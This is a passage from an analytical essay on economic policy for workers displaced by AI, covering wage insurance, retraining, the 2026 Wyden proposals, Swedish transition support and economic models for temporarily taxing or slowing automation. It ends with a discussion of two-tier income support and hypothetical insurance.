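Almost all of this gain came from going back to work about three months sooner. The study found no sign that eligible workers accepted lower pay or worse employers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Workers were willing to accept less, but they also went back sooner, and employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer. Based on earlier research, Hyman and colleagues assume in their model that offers fall by about 2.4% for each three months without a job.

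Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than others to change industry or move to another county, although its early supporters had hoped it would encourage workers to leave declining industries. Eligibility also didn't increase the share who found any job within four years, which was about 80%. Wage insurance therefore speeds up a return to work that would probably have happened anyway, and may do little for people who can't find work at all.

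The scheme appears to have saved the government money:

| Per eligible worker | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| Savings on benefits, plus extra tax | $10,818 |

Slightly more than half of the savings came from lower unemployment benefits. These workers could claim benefits for far longer than the usual 26 weeks, so getting them back to work saved more than it would for most Americans. Even if a national scheme saved nothing on benefits, the government would collect about $3,500 on the extra $18,000 of earnings at the study's income tax rate of 19.3%, which would roughly cover the cost.

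A national scheme might also have a smaller effect on employment. Fewer than 0.3% of people who made new claims for unemployment insurance were eligible for the American scheme, so they hardly affected anyone else's chances of finding work. If millions were eligible, some would take jobs that other people would have got. In the French experiment described earlier, nearly 40% of the gain from help with job search was offset by other job seekers' losses. If the same were true here, the savings would fall from $10,818 to about $6,500, still twice the cost. If the government also saved nothing on benefits, it would collect about $2,100 in extra tax, and the scheme would have a net cost of about $1,000 per eligible worker.

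Employers might also respond by offering lower wages. They didn't know which applicants were eligible for the American scheme, but if everyone were eligible, a firm that had planned to offer $40,000 to someone who used to earn $50,000 could offer $36,000 instead. The worker might still accept, because their income including the subsidy would fall only from $45,000 to $43,000. Taxpayers would then in effect be subsidising the firm.

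Wage insurance also needs simple rules. Canada tried paying 75% of the gap between old and new pay to workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The effects were modest. Germany offered older workers 50% of the gap in the first year and 30% in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job, and few did. In the American scheme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. Only about half of the American workers surveyed knew that wage insurance existed. Hyman and colleagues focused on firms where they expected more workers to use it, and found smaller effects in the same direction when they included all the firms.

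The evidence for wage insurance is good, but it comes from one small scheme and from workers around 50. A 25-year-old has more time to learn a new occupation and might respond differently.

### Longer benefits and retraining

Unemployment benefits help people pay their bills while they look for work, but don't raise their later earnings. In the earlier evidence from Austria and Missouri, longer benefits had no clear effect on later wages. When demand for an occupation disappears, workers' skills in that occupation lose their value, and benefits don't give them new ones.

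Retraining addresses that loss directly, but the new skills have to last long enough to repay the time spent learning them. Suppose a displaced worker can take a $40,000 job now or retrain for a year first. Leaving aside tuition and using a 5% discount rate, the year of lost earnings is worthwhile only if later pay is high enough:

| Years of work after training | Extra pay needed each year | As a share of the $40,000 job |
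|---|---|---|
| 34 | $2,470 | 6% |
| 14 | $4,040 | 10% |
| 5 | $9,240 | 23% |

This is why the American scheme offered people over 50 wage insurance as an alternative to training. AI could put younger workers in the same position. A 30-year-old bookkeeper who trains for an occupation that AI automates five years later would need a 23% pay rise to break even, just like someone close to retirement.

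Workers also have to know which jobs will grow. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* criticised the training under Trade Adjustment Assistance because it had no direct link to a job opening. Training is safer for the worker when an employer helps to design it and follows it with a job offer. Such training is harder to arrange when employers don't know what work they will need people to do in three years.

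Despite these problems, training is the most popular idea in Washington. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many of the bills introduced in Congress focus on it. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), which Mark Warner introduced, would set up a national board to support training in response to AI. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also starts with training, and calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption. Hyman's results on trade suggest that training can work, but that the gains fade where courses are short. Programmes also need to give trainees something to live on, since few displaced workers have a year's savings.

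The best form of payment therefore depends on the worker. Younger people with a realistic chance of entering a growing occupation benefit most from training and income while they train. Wage insurance suits people who could return to work soon but at lower pay. People who can't find work need unemployment benefits. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* combines all three for workers displaced by AI and adds a separate plan for lasting joblessness.

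### American plans in 2026

The largest current proposal in Congress is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a draft bill that Senator Ron Wyden released in October 2026. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend benefits in downturns and cover more kinds of worker. It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people who don't qualify for unemployment benefits, including gig workers. The bill expands an earlier proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025).

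Most of the bill applies whatever the cause of the job loss, which avoids having to prove that AI was responsible. But the bill also creates a programme called Transition Wages for workers displaced by AI. Despite its name, the programme supports people during education and retraining and does not top up the pay of those who take lower-paid jobs. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that it could provide up to 26 extra weeks of support, and cites a Roll Call report that workers who retrain could receive income support for up to two years. If deciding who qualifies takes months, the programme will repeat one of the worst failures of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

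The extension of ordinary benefits may come too late for many displaced workers. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. In the earlier example, workers who take twice as long to find a job would need about 53 weeks of benefits, so 52 weeks is reasonable. But unemployment was 4% in November 2026. If AI eliminated four occupations that each employed 1% of the workforce, and none of their workers found other jobs, unemployment would still reach only about 8%. A rule that was also based on employment in each occupation would extend benefits sooner.

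Wyden's separate tax bill would impose an excise tax on data centre operators and remove several of their tax breaks. The tax would help pay for worker assistance, so the AI industry would contribute without anyone having to trace a layoff to a particular company. The tax is blunt, because operators would pay it whether their customers use AI to replace workers or to help them. It might also lead operators to build new centres abroad, although they could not easily move existing ones.

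Both bills are drafts. Blake notes that Democrats lacked a Senate majority when Wyden released them, so they faced long odds without Republican support.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published two days before Wyden's proposals, also favours a general scheme. The institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, wants larger and longer unemployment benefits and wider eligibility. It also wants to change employers' incentives so that they don't gain when workers go without benefits. It warns that a separate AI programme would have problems with eligibility and funding, and that Congress might fail to renew it, as happened with Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022. Equitable Growth draws similar conclusions from the trade programme's history, and adds that the government should limit how many days it can take to approve help.

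Wage insurance has had supporters in Washington for decades. In 2005, the economist Robert Litan co-wrote a Brookings proposal to insure permanently displaced workers against lower wages as well as unemployment. In 2016, President Obama proposed a general version that would have replaced half of lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years, for displaced workers who had spent at least three years with their employer. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) applies the idea of transition insurance to disruption from AI.

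The American trade scheme gives a rough idea of what general wage insurance would cost. At the same cost per eligible worker, about $3,100, a general scheme covering a million newly displaced workers a year would cost $3.1 billion a year before any savings. If all of them claimed the average payment of $5,600, the cost would be $5.6 billion. Paying workers for ten years instead of two would cost several times as much but cover much more of their loss.

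General wage insurance also makes the choice between general and targeted cover less important. It pays nothing to people who quickly find a job at their old wage and most to those whose pay falls furthest, up to the cap. If workers displaced by AI take larger pay cuts than other laid-off workers, they will receive more without having to prove that AI was responsible.

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that labour unions administer unemployment benefits and retraining. Hertel-Fernandez wants to rebuild the unions as well as the safety net, because unions once gave American workers a say in how employers introduced new technology.

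Unions could plausibly increase the low number of applications, since their staff can explain the rules to people they already know. But union membership in the United States is at a historic low, and the young people whom firms are not hiring are unlikely to be members. Unions would need to serve non-members on equal terms, and a public body would have to check that they did. People who dislike unions may also see the plan as a way of funding them, which would make the insurance easier for a later government to abolish.

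### Transition support in Sweden

Sweden shows that unions can help to run such a system. Most unemployment funds in its voluntary scheme have links to unions. Since the 1970s, employers and unions have also jointly run job security councils, which help workers who are made redundant. Employers fund the councils through a payroll levy. Advisers can start work as soon as an employee gets notice, without having to establish whether AI, imports or a recession caused the job loss.

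In 2022 Sweden introduced a grant for mid-career workers who want to study. It pays up to 80% of their wage, subject to a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. They don't have to lose their jobs first, so a bookkeeper who expects AI to take over the work can retrain while still employed. This deals with delay better than any deadline for approving claims. But the grant also goes to some people who would have kept their jobs anyway or paid for the course themselves.

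Most of the councils' clients find new work, but many would have done so without help, so their success rate doesn't show how much difference the councils make. The system relies on agreements that cover most Swedish workers. An American version would need a law requiring employers to contribute.

Kurzarbeit, Germany's best-known scheme, is less suitable for displacement by AI. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* gives it as an example of wage insurance and credits it with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But Kurzarbeit replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their employers temporarily cut their hours. This helps in a recession by preserving jobs until demand returns, but it only postpones layoffs if AI has permanently replaced the work.

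### Whether these programmes fail the people they serve

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm oppose the growing support for large new programmes of training, unemployment assistance and income supplements. They argue that such safety nets have failed in the past and could leave millions of workers idle.

Critics have a strong case against the way Trade Adjustment Assistance operated. It reached only a small share of the workers who lost jobs to trade, many of them had to wait, and approval standards changed from one government to the next. If Mathematica is right, it also left participants worse off than if they had gone straight back to work.

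But most of the people the programme failed never received its help. Among workers who did, Hyman's study found large gains from retraining, and Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance increased both employment and earnings. The programme's failure to reach people is a reason to simplify the rules and pay faster. It would be a reason to give up on public support only if every government programme had the same problem. Ordinary unemployment insurance has gaps, but it has paid millions of people who did not have to show why their employers laid them off.

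Paying unemployment benefits for longer would keep some people out of work longer, but it would not leave millions idle. Cohen and Ganong's estimates suggest that doubling the maximum duration from 26 to 52 weeks would lengthen claims by about a fifth, so someone who would have claimed for 20 weeks would claim for about 24. Even if seven million people each claimed for four extra weeks, the added time would equal about 540,000 people out of work for a full year. The total loss of work would be smaller than that, because other people would take some of the jobs the claimants didn't.

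Solon and Gramm's criticism is wrong for wage insurance, because people can collect it only if they have a job. The criticism would apply more to a scheme that paid people only while they stayed out of work. Unlike wage insurance, Wyden's draft favours retraining over taking a lower-paid job. It offers up to 26 extra weeks of support to people who retrain, but a displaced bookkeeper who takes a job at two thirds of the old wage would get nothing from Transition Wages to make up the difference.

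## Deciding whether to slow automation as well

Every programme described so far pays workers after they lose a job. A government could also reduce the losses by slowing automation, so that fewer people have to change occupation at the same time. A slowdown reduces output, so it makes sense only if it achieves something that payments to displaced workers cannot.

### Why firms may automate too fast

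Beraja and Zorzi (2024) make the most detailed case for a slowdown in *Inefficient Automation*. Their model has two groups of occupations, and firms can automate only one of them. Automation lowers wages in that group and raises them in the other, because the two kinds of work complement each other. The argument has four steps:

1. Displaced workers move slowly. Chances to change occupation come at random, a move may involve a spell of unemployment or retraining, and people who move lose some of their productivity for good. Their income therefore falls at first and then partly recovers.
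2. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but nobody will lend to them.
3. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate. That rate reflects people who are not short of money, for whom income in a few years' time is worth almost as much as income now. To a displaced worker who can't borrow, income now is worth much more.
4. Automation cuts the worker's income most in the early years, and firms ignore this when they decide how much to automate.

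Suppose a displaced worker lives on 60 during the move and on 85 afterwards. With relative risk aversion of 2, an extra unit during the move is worth (85/60)², or about 2 units afterwards. Leaving interest aside, someone with a steady income would value a unit equally in both periods. If slower automation gives the worker 1 more during the move and 1.5 less later, while people in the other occupations get 1 less now and 1.5 more later, both groups are better off. The slowdown works like a loan that no bank would make. A small slowdown also costs very little, because the last task a firm chooses to automate is barely profitable.

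This is why a government might slow automation even if it gives no extra weight to poorer people's money. It only has to believe that the same person needs money more in some years than in others. This is a case of constrained inefficiency in which changes in wages move income between years instead of between states of the world.

The argument depends on the missing insurance market, since Beraja and Zorzi note that the outcome would be efficient if workers could insure themselves before firms automated their occupations. It also depends on displaced workers' incomes recovering gradually. If workers could move to other occupations instantly, or could never move at all, their income would fall once and stay down. They would then have no higher future income to borrow against, and this reason for slowing automation would disappear.

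### A temporary tax

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to American wages since 1980, treating routine jobs as the ones that firms can automate. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax, and in 22 years under the best policy. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, peaks at 6.5% to 7% after a decade and is close to zero by year 25, because it has nothing left to correct once workers have moved.

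The policy is worth as much as a 0.80% rise in consumption to workers who start out in the automated occupations. Other workers lose 0.19%, and people who enter the labour market later lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. For someone who earns and spends $65,000 a year, the average in the model, 0.80% is $520 a year and 0.19% is about $120. In the simpler theoretical version of the model, the government can compensate the other workers by limiting how many people move into their occupations. The numerical version leaves this out, so the tax makes some people worse off.

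The 2022 working-paper version of *Inefficient Automation*, by Beraja and Zorzi (2022), gives a gain of about 4%:

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Years for automation to get halfway, no tax | 20 | 16 |
| Years for automation to get halfway, best tax | 47 | 22 |
| Gain, government indifferent to equality | 3.8% | 0.20% |
| Rate at which people discount the future | 10.2% | 4% |
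| Relative risk aversion | 2 | 1 |

The assumptions in the last two rows tend to make the gain larger in the working paper, because more impatient and more cautious people suffer more from a temporary fall in income. The two versions also model the cost of automation differently, so these rows may not explain the whole gap. The published version still advises slowing automation, but its estimated benefit is about 95% smaller. The published figure is the better guide, because that version reproduces how far and how fast wages in routine and other jobs actually diverged.

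AI could make the benefit larger or smaller than 0.20%. Wages in routine jobs took decades to fall behind, and Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when they assumed that this happened faster. If AI devalued an occupation within five years, slowing automation would be more useful. But Beraja and Zorzi also point out that language-processing AI tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than the cashiers and factory workers whom earlier machines replaced.

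Another difficulty is that the payroll evidence shows the largest losses so far among 22- to 25-year-olds whom firms did not hire. In the model, new workers simply choose another occupation when they start, and the tax leaves them slightly worse off.

### If workers already have support

In theory, a government that could pay displaced workers enough, early enough, would not need to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi consider such payments unrealistic, partly because the government would need to know whom to pay and partly because the taxes that fund the payments could push other workers into financial difficulty.

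According to the working paper's abstract, slowing automation has important benefits even under "generous social insurance policies". The paper tested this with a single payment of $10,000 to everyone in the automated occupations, funded by government borrowing. For a government indifferent to equality, the payment alone produced a gain of 0.3%, the tax alone 3.8%, and both together 3.9%. For a government that also valued equality, the gains were 3.0%, 5.9% and 8.7%, respectively.

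But $10,000 is less than two months of average pay in the model, so it could hardly support someone through a long move. Another test in the working paper gives a better indication of what good insurance would do. When households had much more in savings that they could easily spend, the gain from the tax fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Insurance that kept displaced workers' spending steady should have a similar effect, although the paper doesn't test it.

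The published version instead calculates what wage supplements would cost if they helped workers as much as the tax does. The government would have to pay the average worker in the automated occupations $19,116 in present value. Beraja and Zorzi put the total at about $1.1 trillion, or $923 billion after a contribution from other workers. The figure for Trade Adjustment Assistance on the same basis is $27.6 billion. They conclude that wage supplements could be a costly substitute for slowing automation.

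The comparison makes the supplements look less affordable than they are. More than half the workforce counts as automated in the model, so the scheme covers tens of millions of people. At the 2% interest rate implied by the comparison, $923 billion is equivalent to about $18 billion a year. That is over 30 times the old trade programme's budget, but the United States could afford it.

### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

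Economists had already proposed taxing robots for a different reason. As Beraja and Zorzi describe them, Costinot and Werning (2023) and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) assume that firms automate efficiently and that the government will give up some output to help the people who lose. Workers change jobs without delay in Costinot and Werning's model and can borrow freely in Guerreiro and colleagues', so neither model includes workers who are short of money while they wait for their incomes to recover.

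A government with no preference for equality would set both of these taxes at zero from the start, but it would still impose Beraja and Zorzi's tax until workers had finished changing jobs. The robot tax of Guerreiro and colleagues is also temporary, but according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), it falls to zero only as the displaced generation retires and new workers choose their occupations knowing what robots can do.

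In the model of a 2026 note, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, a tax on AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

Existing taxes may also encourage too much automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. If the government set both taxes at their best levels, it would have no reason to tax automation separately. If it could not change them, an automation tax of 10.15% would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%, so the country would give up small savings to keep jobs.

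That argument rests on the tax bias, not on missing insurance. It suggests that a sensible first step is to remove the tax advantage for machines before penalising their use. Beraja and Zorzi likewise stress that their result may call only for a temporary cut in automation subsidies, such as South Korea's reduction of its automation tax credit.

### Subsidising jobs at risk

A government could also pay firms to keep workers whom AI might replace. Wang and Wong (2026) argue for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a Richmond Fed working paper. In their model, AI improves by learning from the workers who use it. It makes those workers more productive, but it can also let their employers replace them. When a firm becomes able to replace a worker, it tries to renegotiate the wage, and it replaces the worker if they can't agree.

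In a model calibrated to American data, AI roughly triples productivity and reduces employment by 23%, with half the loss in the first five years. The best subsidy for jobs at risk raises welfare by 26.6% in the short run and by more than 50% in the long run.

The case for the subsidy doesn't depend on missing insurance. Wang and Wong assume that people are risk neutral, meaning they don't mind swings in income, so insurance would be worth nothing to them. The subsidy helps because unemployed people take time to find work and each firm ignores what its workers teach the AI that other firms use. Keeping more people in work therefore makes AI improve faster, so unlike an automation tax, the subsidy slows displacement without slowing the technology.

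The size of the gain depends heavily on that learning. In the model, AI's capability grows in proportion to the number of people in work and decays at a fixed rate, so it stops growing once employment has fallen far enough. Actual AI systems also improve through research and larger training runs, which can continue however many people firms lay off. The 23% is also uncertain, because with higher replacement costs or more bargaining power for firms, the same model can produce unlimited growth in which employment rises slightly.

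The subsidy would also be hard to target. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and AI would replace 100 of them, but the government can't tell which. A subsidy of 10% of the wage for all 1,000 costs as much as 100 full wages. Even if it saves every job at risk, the government spends a full wage for each job saved.

### Spending that layoffs destroy

Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales are at firms other than the one that dismissed them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms therefore automate so much that it reduces even their own profits.

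In their model, *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

If there are *N* equal firms, the one that automates bears only ℓ/*N* of this loss. Suppose the wage is 100, AI does the same task for 30, workers spend half their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost wages. Automating a task then saves 70 but reduces spending in the industry by 35. One firm among many would gain nearly 70 by automating the task, because other firms bear most of the lost spending, while all the firms together would gain only 35. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and we assume the difficulty rises at a rate that leads competing firms to automate twice as much as they would if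 they acted together.

The excess shrinks as support for displaced workers improves:

| Share of lost wages replaced | Spending lost per automated task | Automation, compared with the joint best | Tax per automated task that removes the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 3.5 times | 50 |
| 30% | 35 | 2 times | 35 |
| 60% | 20 | 1.4 times | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | the same | 0 |

Wage insurance and severance pay help in this model because they go to people who have lost their jobs. A basic income doesn't reduce excess automation, since people receive it whether or not a firm lays them off. A proportional tax on profits doesn't reduce it either, because the level of automation that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax.

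The result depends on the spending really being lost. In the basic version of the model, firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their gains there, the excess automation shrinks. The model also covers only one industry, so it leaves out any sales that other industries gain.

Measuring the damage in money creates a more serious problem. In the basic version of the model, firms produce and sell as many goods after the layoffs as before, but at a lower price. The welfare measure adds up the incomes of workers and owners but leaves out what buyers gain from cheaper goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept a related point about more productive AI, that their measure understates the gains in what people can buy. The model shows why firms that foresee a fall in spending may still automate, but it is weak evidence that society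 as a whole would be better off if they held back.

### What a slowdown gives up

The obvious objection to slowing AI is that it forgoes output that could pay for compensation. In the worker-and-owner example, blocking AI saves the worker 60 but costs the owner 120, so taxing the owner is the better remedy unless more than half the money is lost in the transfer. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) likewise looks for ways to redistribute among workers without limiting adoption. It points out that AI's productivity determines both how much workers lose and how much income there is to tax.

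This is a strong objection to a ban, but a weaker one to a small, temporary tax, which mainly stops projects that were barely worth doing. The objection becomes stronger as AI becomes more useful. In Beraja and Zorzi's published model, automation raises consumption by only 5.3% over 40 years, so delaying it by a few years loses little. Delaying a technology that raised output by 30%, as in the worker-and-owner example, would lose much more.

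Governments also can't easily tell which uses of AI displace workers. Beraja and Zorzi give examples of automation where this is fairly clear, such as Nevada's excise tax on transport companies that use self-driving vehicles and Geneva's proposed tax on shops with automated tills. They concede that it could be harder to tell with AI algorithms. A call centre may use the same software to suggest replies to its staff and to answer customers without them, so a tax on the software would be as blunt as Wyden's tax on data centres.

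Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records. Beraja and Zorzi suggest charging firms for layoffs instead, through severance pay or higher payroll taxes, although firms that shrink by hiring fewer people would avoid the charge.

A country that acts alone may also lose business to others. If the Philippines taxed AI in its call centres and other countries did not, foreign clients could move their contracts, and the staff would lose their jobs anyway. Hospitals, shops and taxi firms can't move abroad so easily, but much of the work most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, can be done in another country.

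A partial agreement would achieve little, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula for groups of firms. If a quarter of the firms in a large industry acted together, they would remove a quarter of their own excess automation. The other firms would change nothing, so the industry's total excess would fall by only about 6%. A government could force its own firms to cut more, but they would bear the cost while foreign rivals shared the benefit.

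### When to slow automation

For a government whose concern is workers' missing insurance, slowing automation adds to what insurance can do only if all of these are true:

1. **Transfers fall short.** The government can't get enough money to displaced workers while they are moving, or can do so only at a higher cost than the output it would lose by waiting.
2. **Workers can't borrow against a recovery.** Their pay will partly recover, but they have too little savings or credit to last until then.
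3. **Speed is the problem.** AI displaces people faster than they can move, and the policy would actually slow displacement at home instead of sending the work abroad.

The third condition matters because places in new occupations can run out. Suppose AI displaces a million people and the country can retrain 100,000 a year. If displacement takes ten years, nobody has to wait, but if it takes two, the average wait is four years and the last people displaced wait eight. A government could also shorten the wait by paying for more training places, and it should compare the cost of that with the cost of delaying AI.

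If AI has only a small effect on jobs, the third condition fails and insurance is enough. In a hard transition, all three conditions could hold, especially for people whose benefits end after 26 weeks. If demand for labour collapses permanently, the second condition fails. A slowdown would then postpone the loss without helping anyone get by until conditions improve, and the government would need another reason to slow automation, such as a preference for equality.

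In 2026 American unemployment was still low and experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI had not fallen behind, so the pace of automation was not yet the problem. Faster payments to displaced workers and equal tax treatment of labour and software would be better first steps than a new tax on AI. The case for a temporary tax would be much stronger if experienced workers began losing jobs faster than they could find new ones and payments still reached them months late.

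## Planning for wages that do not recover

If AI eventually does most work more cheaply than people can, slowing it down only delays the fall in wages. Governments would then have to support people who will never earn their old pay again, which insurance designed for temporary unemployment cannot do.

### Where unemployment insurance stops working

Unemployment insurance is affordable because most claims end quickly. For a worker who earned 100 a year, a benefit of half the wage costs 25 if it lasts six months. If it lasts for the remaining 20 years of a career, its present value is 623 at a 5% discount rate.

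People in work also have to outnumber claimants by a wide margin. If 5 workers in 100 are unemployed and receive 40 each, while the other 95 earn 100 each, a contribution of 2.1% of wages pays for the benefit. If 30 are unemployed and competition from AI has pushed the others' wages down to 80, claims are six times as large, the wage bill is 41% smaller, and the contribution rises to 21%. AI Frontiers expects displacement to erode the finances of social insurance in this way, possibly sooner than an ageing population does.

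General taxation has a similar weakness. In Britain, income tax and national insurance supplied 42% of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

Young people who never find a first job have no previous wage to insure, and other support may also be inadequate. In Empiricrafting's interview *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, the labour economist points out that Americans classed as able-bodied adults cannot get food stamps unless they work or look for work. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, add that people who spend years out of work earn smaller state pensions, and that many would lose employer-provided health insurance.

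### Marinescu's two tiers

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes one programme for workers who can find other jobs and another for a lasting shortage of jobs. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The second, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash from a tax on the digital sector. A government could start with a tax close to zero and raise both the tax and the payment if jobs disappeared for good. Marinescu told Empiricrafting that a massive net loss of jobs is not the most likely outcome, but that a prudent government should have something ready for it.

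One of the two programmes is insurance and the other is redistribution. Adjustment insurance pays people who lose a particular job and replaces part of the wage they earned there. The dividend goes to everyone, whatever they used to earn.

Anthropic (2026), the AI company, describes how a government could move gradually from insuring each worker's own loss to paying everyone the same amount. Its policy framework for the United States would extend unemployment benefits as conditions worsened and move the amounts towards a common floor. Suppose two people lose jobs that paid 100 and 40, and each receives half their old wage, or 50 and 20. If the payments converge on a floor of 30 over five years, the first person ends up with 20 less and the second with 10 more. The change is justified because a wage from ten years ago is a poor guide to what someone would be earning now.

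Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells the kind of system that may displace these workers. In its framework, it lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use but endorses none of them. Marinescu is on the company's economic advisory board.

### When to switch

A two-tier plan needs an observable trigger. Anthropic proposes using mainly the unemployment rate, with one set of measures at about 5%, a second at about 10%, and a third when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. It also proposes that governments watch wages, labour force participation, underemployment and labour's share of national income.

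A rule that ties permanent income support to the unemployment rate could start support when it isn't needed or fail to start it when it is. In April 2020 the US rate reached 14.8%, the highest in a monthly series that began in 1948, and six months later it was below 7%. Such a rule would have started permanent support in response to a lockdown.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. In the worst of Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios, AI permanently displaces 6% of workers over 30 years. Unemployment rises by only two percentage points, because most of these people stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. If unemployment started at 4%, it would reach 6%, which is still closest to Anthropic's lowest tier. Meanwhile, the share of adults with a job would fall from about 60% to 55%.

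A better trigger would combine the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 with economic growth. Employment and output fall together in a recession, but if AI is replacing workers permanently, employment falls while output reaches new records. A government could start raising the dividend once the employment rate had been three percentage points below its previous peak for two years, provided that output per person was above its own peak. It would also need to track what displaced workers earn a few years later, since a person who now earns 40 instead of 100 still counts as employed.

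A worker whose benefits last 26 weeks could wait two years for the dividend, so adjustment insurance would have to keep paying until the dividend took over. The dividend could then grow with each further percentage point of lost employment, so a small error in the statistics would matter less than if the full dividend started at a single threshold. The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* suggests a similar mechanism for public employment. The rate of an AI tax would change as often as necessary to fund new jobs as fast as AI eliminated old ones. The proposal is modelled on an American telephone levy whose rate changes every quarter.

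### Insurance that people would have bought

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed the best-known argument for treating this kind of support as insurance, in the second part of *What Is Equality?* (1981). He imagined people who start with equal resources and know their own talents, but not how much anyone will pay for them, and asked how much insurance they would buy against low earnings. He argued that the government should collect as taxes the premiums they would have paid, and pay out the benefits they would have chosen.

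Dworkin thought they would insure themselves for a moderate income but not for a very high one. Cover for a high income would be so expensive that anyone who turned out to have valuable talents would have to work as hard as they could just to pay the premium.

Korinek and Stiglitz use a similar thought experiment to argue that compensation corrects a market failure. But the usual efficiency argument considers the trades people would have made with their existing wealth, whereas Dworkin first makes their resources equal. In the worker-and-owner example, with a 10% chance of AI, insuring before people know their roles instead of afterwards raises the worker's consumption in the AI state from 123 to 130. The additional 7 compensates the worker for being a worker rather than an owner, which a market would not do.

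One objection is that nobody signed this contract. Dworkin himself had made the point a few years earlier in a review of John Rawls's theory of justice, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would have agreed, but that patient both bears the risk and gets the benefit. AI owners would be paying for somebody else's benefit, and they would refuse once they knew they were owners.

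Defenders can reply that the imaginary purchase is a way to work out what is fair, and that the duty to pay comes from fairness, not from a promise. If luck decides whose skills keep their value, the insurance people would have chosen on equal terms is a reasonable measure of how much the lucky owe. This is a good reply, but it gives up the main attraction of the efficiency argument, which was that people could accept that argument without agreeing on what is fair.

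The answer also depends on when the imagined purchase takes place:

| When people buy the insurance | Worker's consumption in the AI state | Payment from each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before they know their roles | 130 | 90 |
| Roles known, 1% chance of AI | 129 | 89 |
| Roles known, 10% chance | 123 | 83 |
| Roles known, 50% chance | 91 | 51 |
| Roles known, 90% chance | 51 | 11 |
| After AI has arrived | 40 | 0 |

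People can justify generous compensation or none at all by choosing an earlier or later date for the hypothetical insurance decision. Dworkin's supporters would defend the first row, because every later date lets people benefit from luck they already know about. But if people should choose insurance without knowing their role, it is hard to say why they should know their talents, parents or nationality. Without that knowledge, they would insure against almost every disadvantage, and hypothetical insurance would justify most of what people ordinarily call redistribution.

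Public support could cover only the risks that people could not have foreseen when they chose their occupation. This rule would protect a bookkeeper who trained in 2010 better than one who trained in 2026, and would require the government to judge what each of them should have known.

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by holding a real vote before the outcome is known. Marinescu argues in the interview that people will find it easier to agree to put money aside while they don't know who will win and who will lose. This would be a real agreement, binding by law, rather than an imagined one. The uncertainty is already uneven, though. The founders of AI companies have a fair idea of whether they will win or lose, and they can spend money to influence the vote.

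Marinescu also gives a reason for public support that does not depend on insurance. She argues that society is choosing to let companies deploy AI quickly, as it once chose free trade, and should therefore help the people this choice hurts. The podcast's co-host Seth Benzell objects that AI would arrive without any policy, so one could equally call a ban the choice and say that the people it held back deserve compensation. Marinescu concedes that the right starting point is debatable.

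### Redistribution without insurance

The simplest argument for supporting displaced workers is that money does more good for someone with little of it. In the worker-and-owner example, an extra unit in the AI state is worth about thirty times as much to the worker as to the owner. Dynan and colleagues also mention the concern that very rich people can turn their wealth into political power. Neither argument depends on an imaginary contract or on a date.

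Arguments based on fairness or democracy require people to accept a view about those values, and they support a different kind of payment from the insurance argument. A cleaner who has always earned 40 is as poor as an accountant whose wage has fallen from 100 to 40, so an argument based on need supports paying them the same amount. The insurance argument supports paying the accountant more. As years pass and the accountant's old wage becomes less relevant, the case for treating them differently weakens, which supports Anthropic's common floor.

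### What would be left to share

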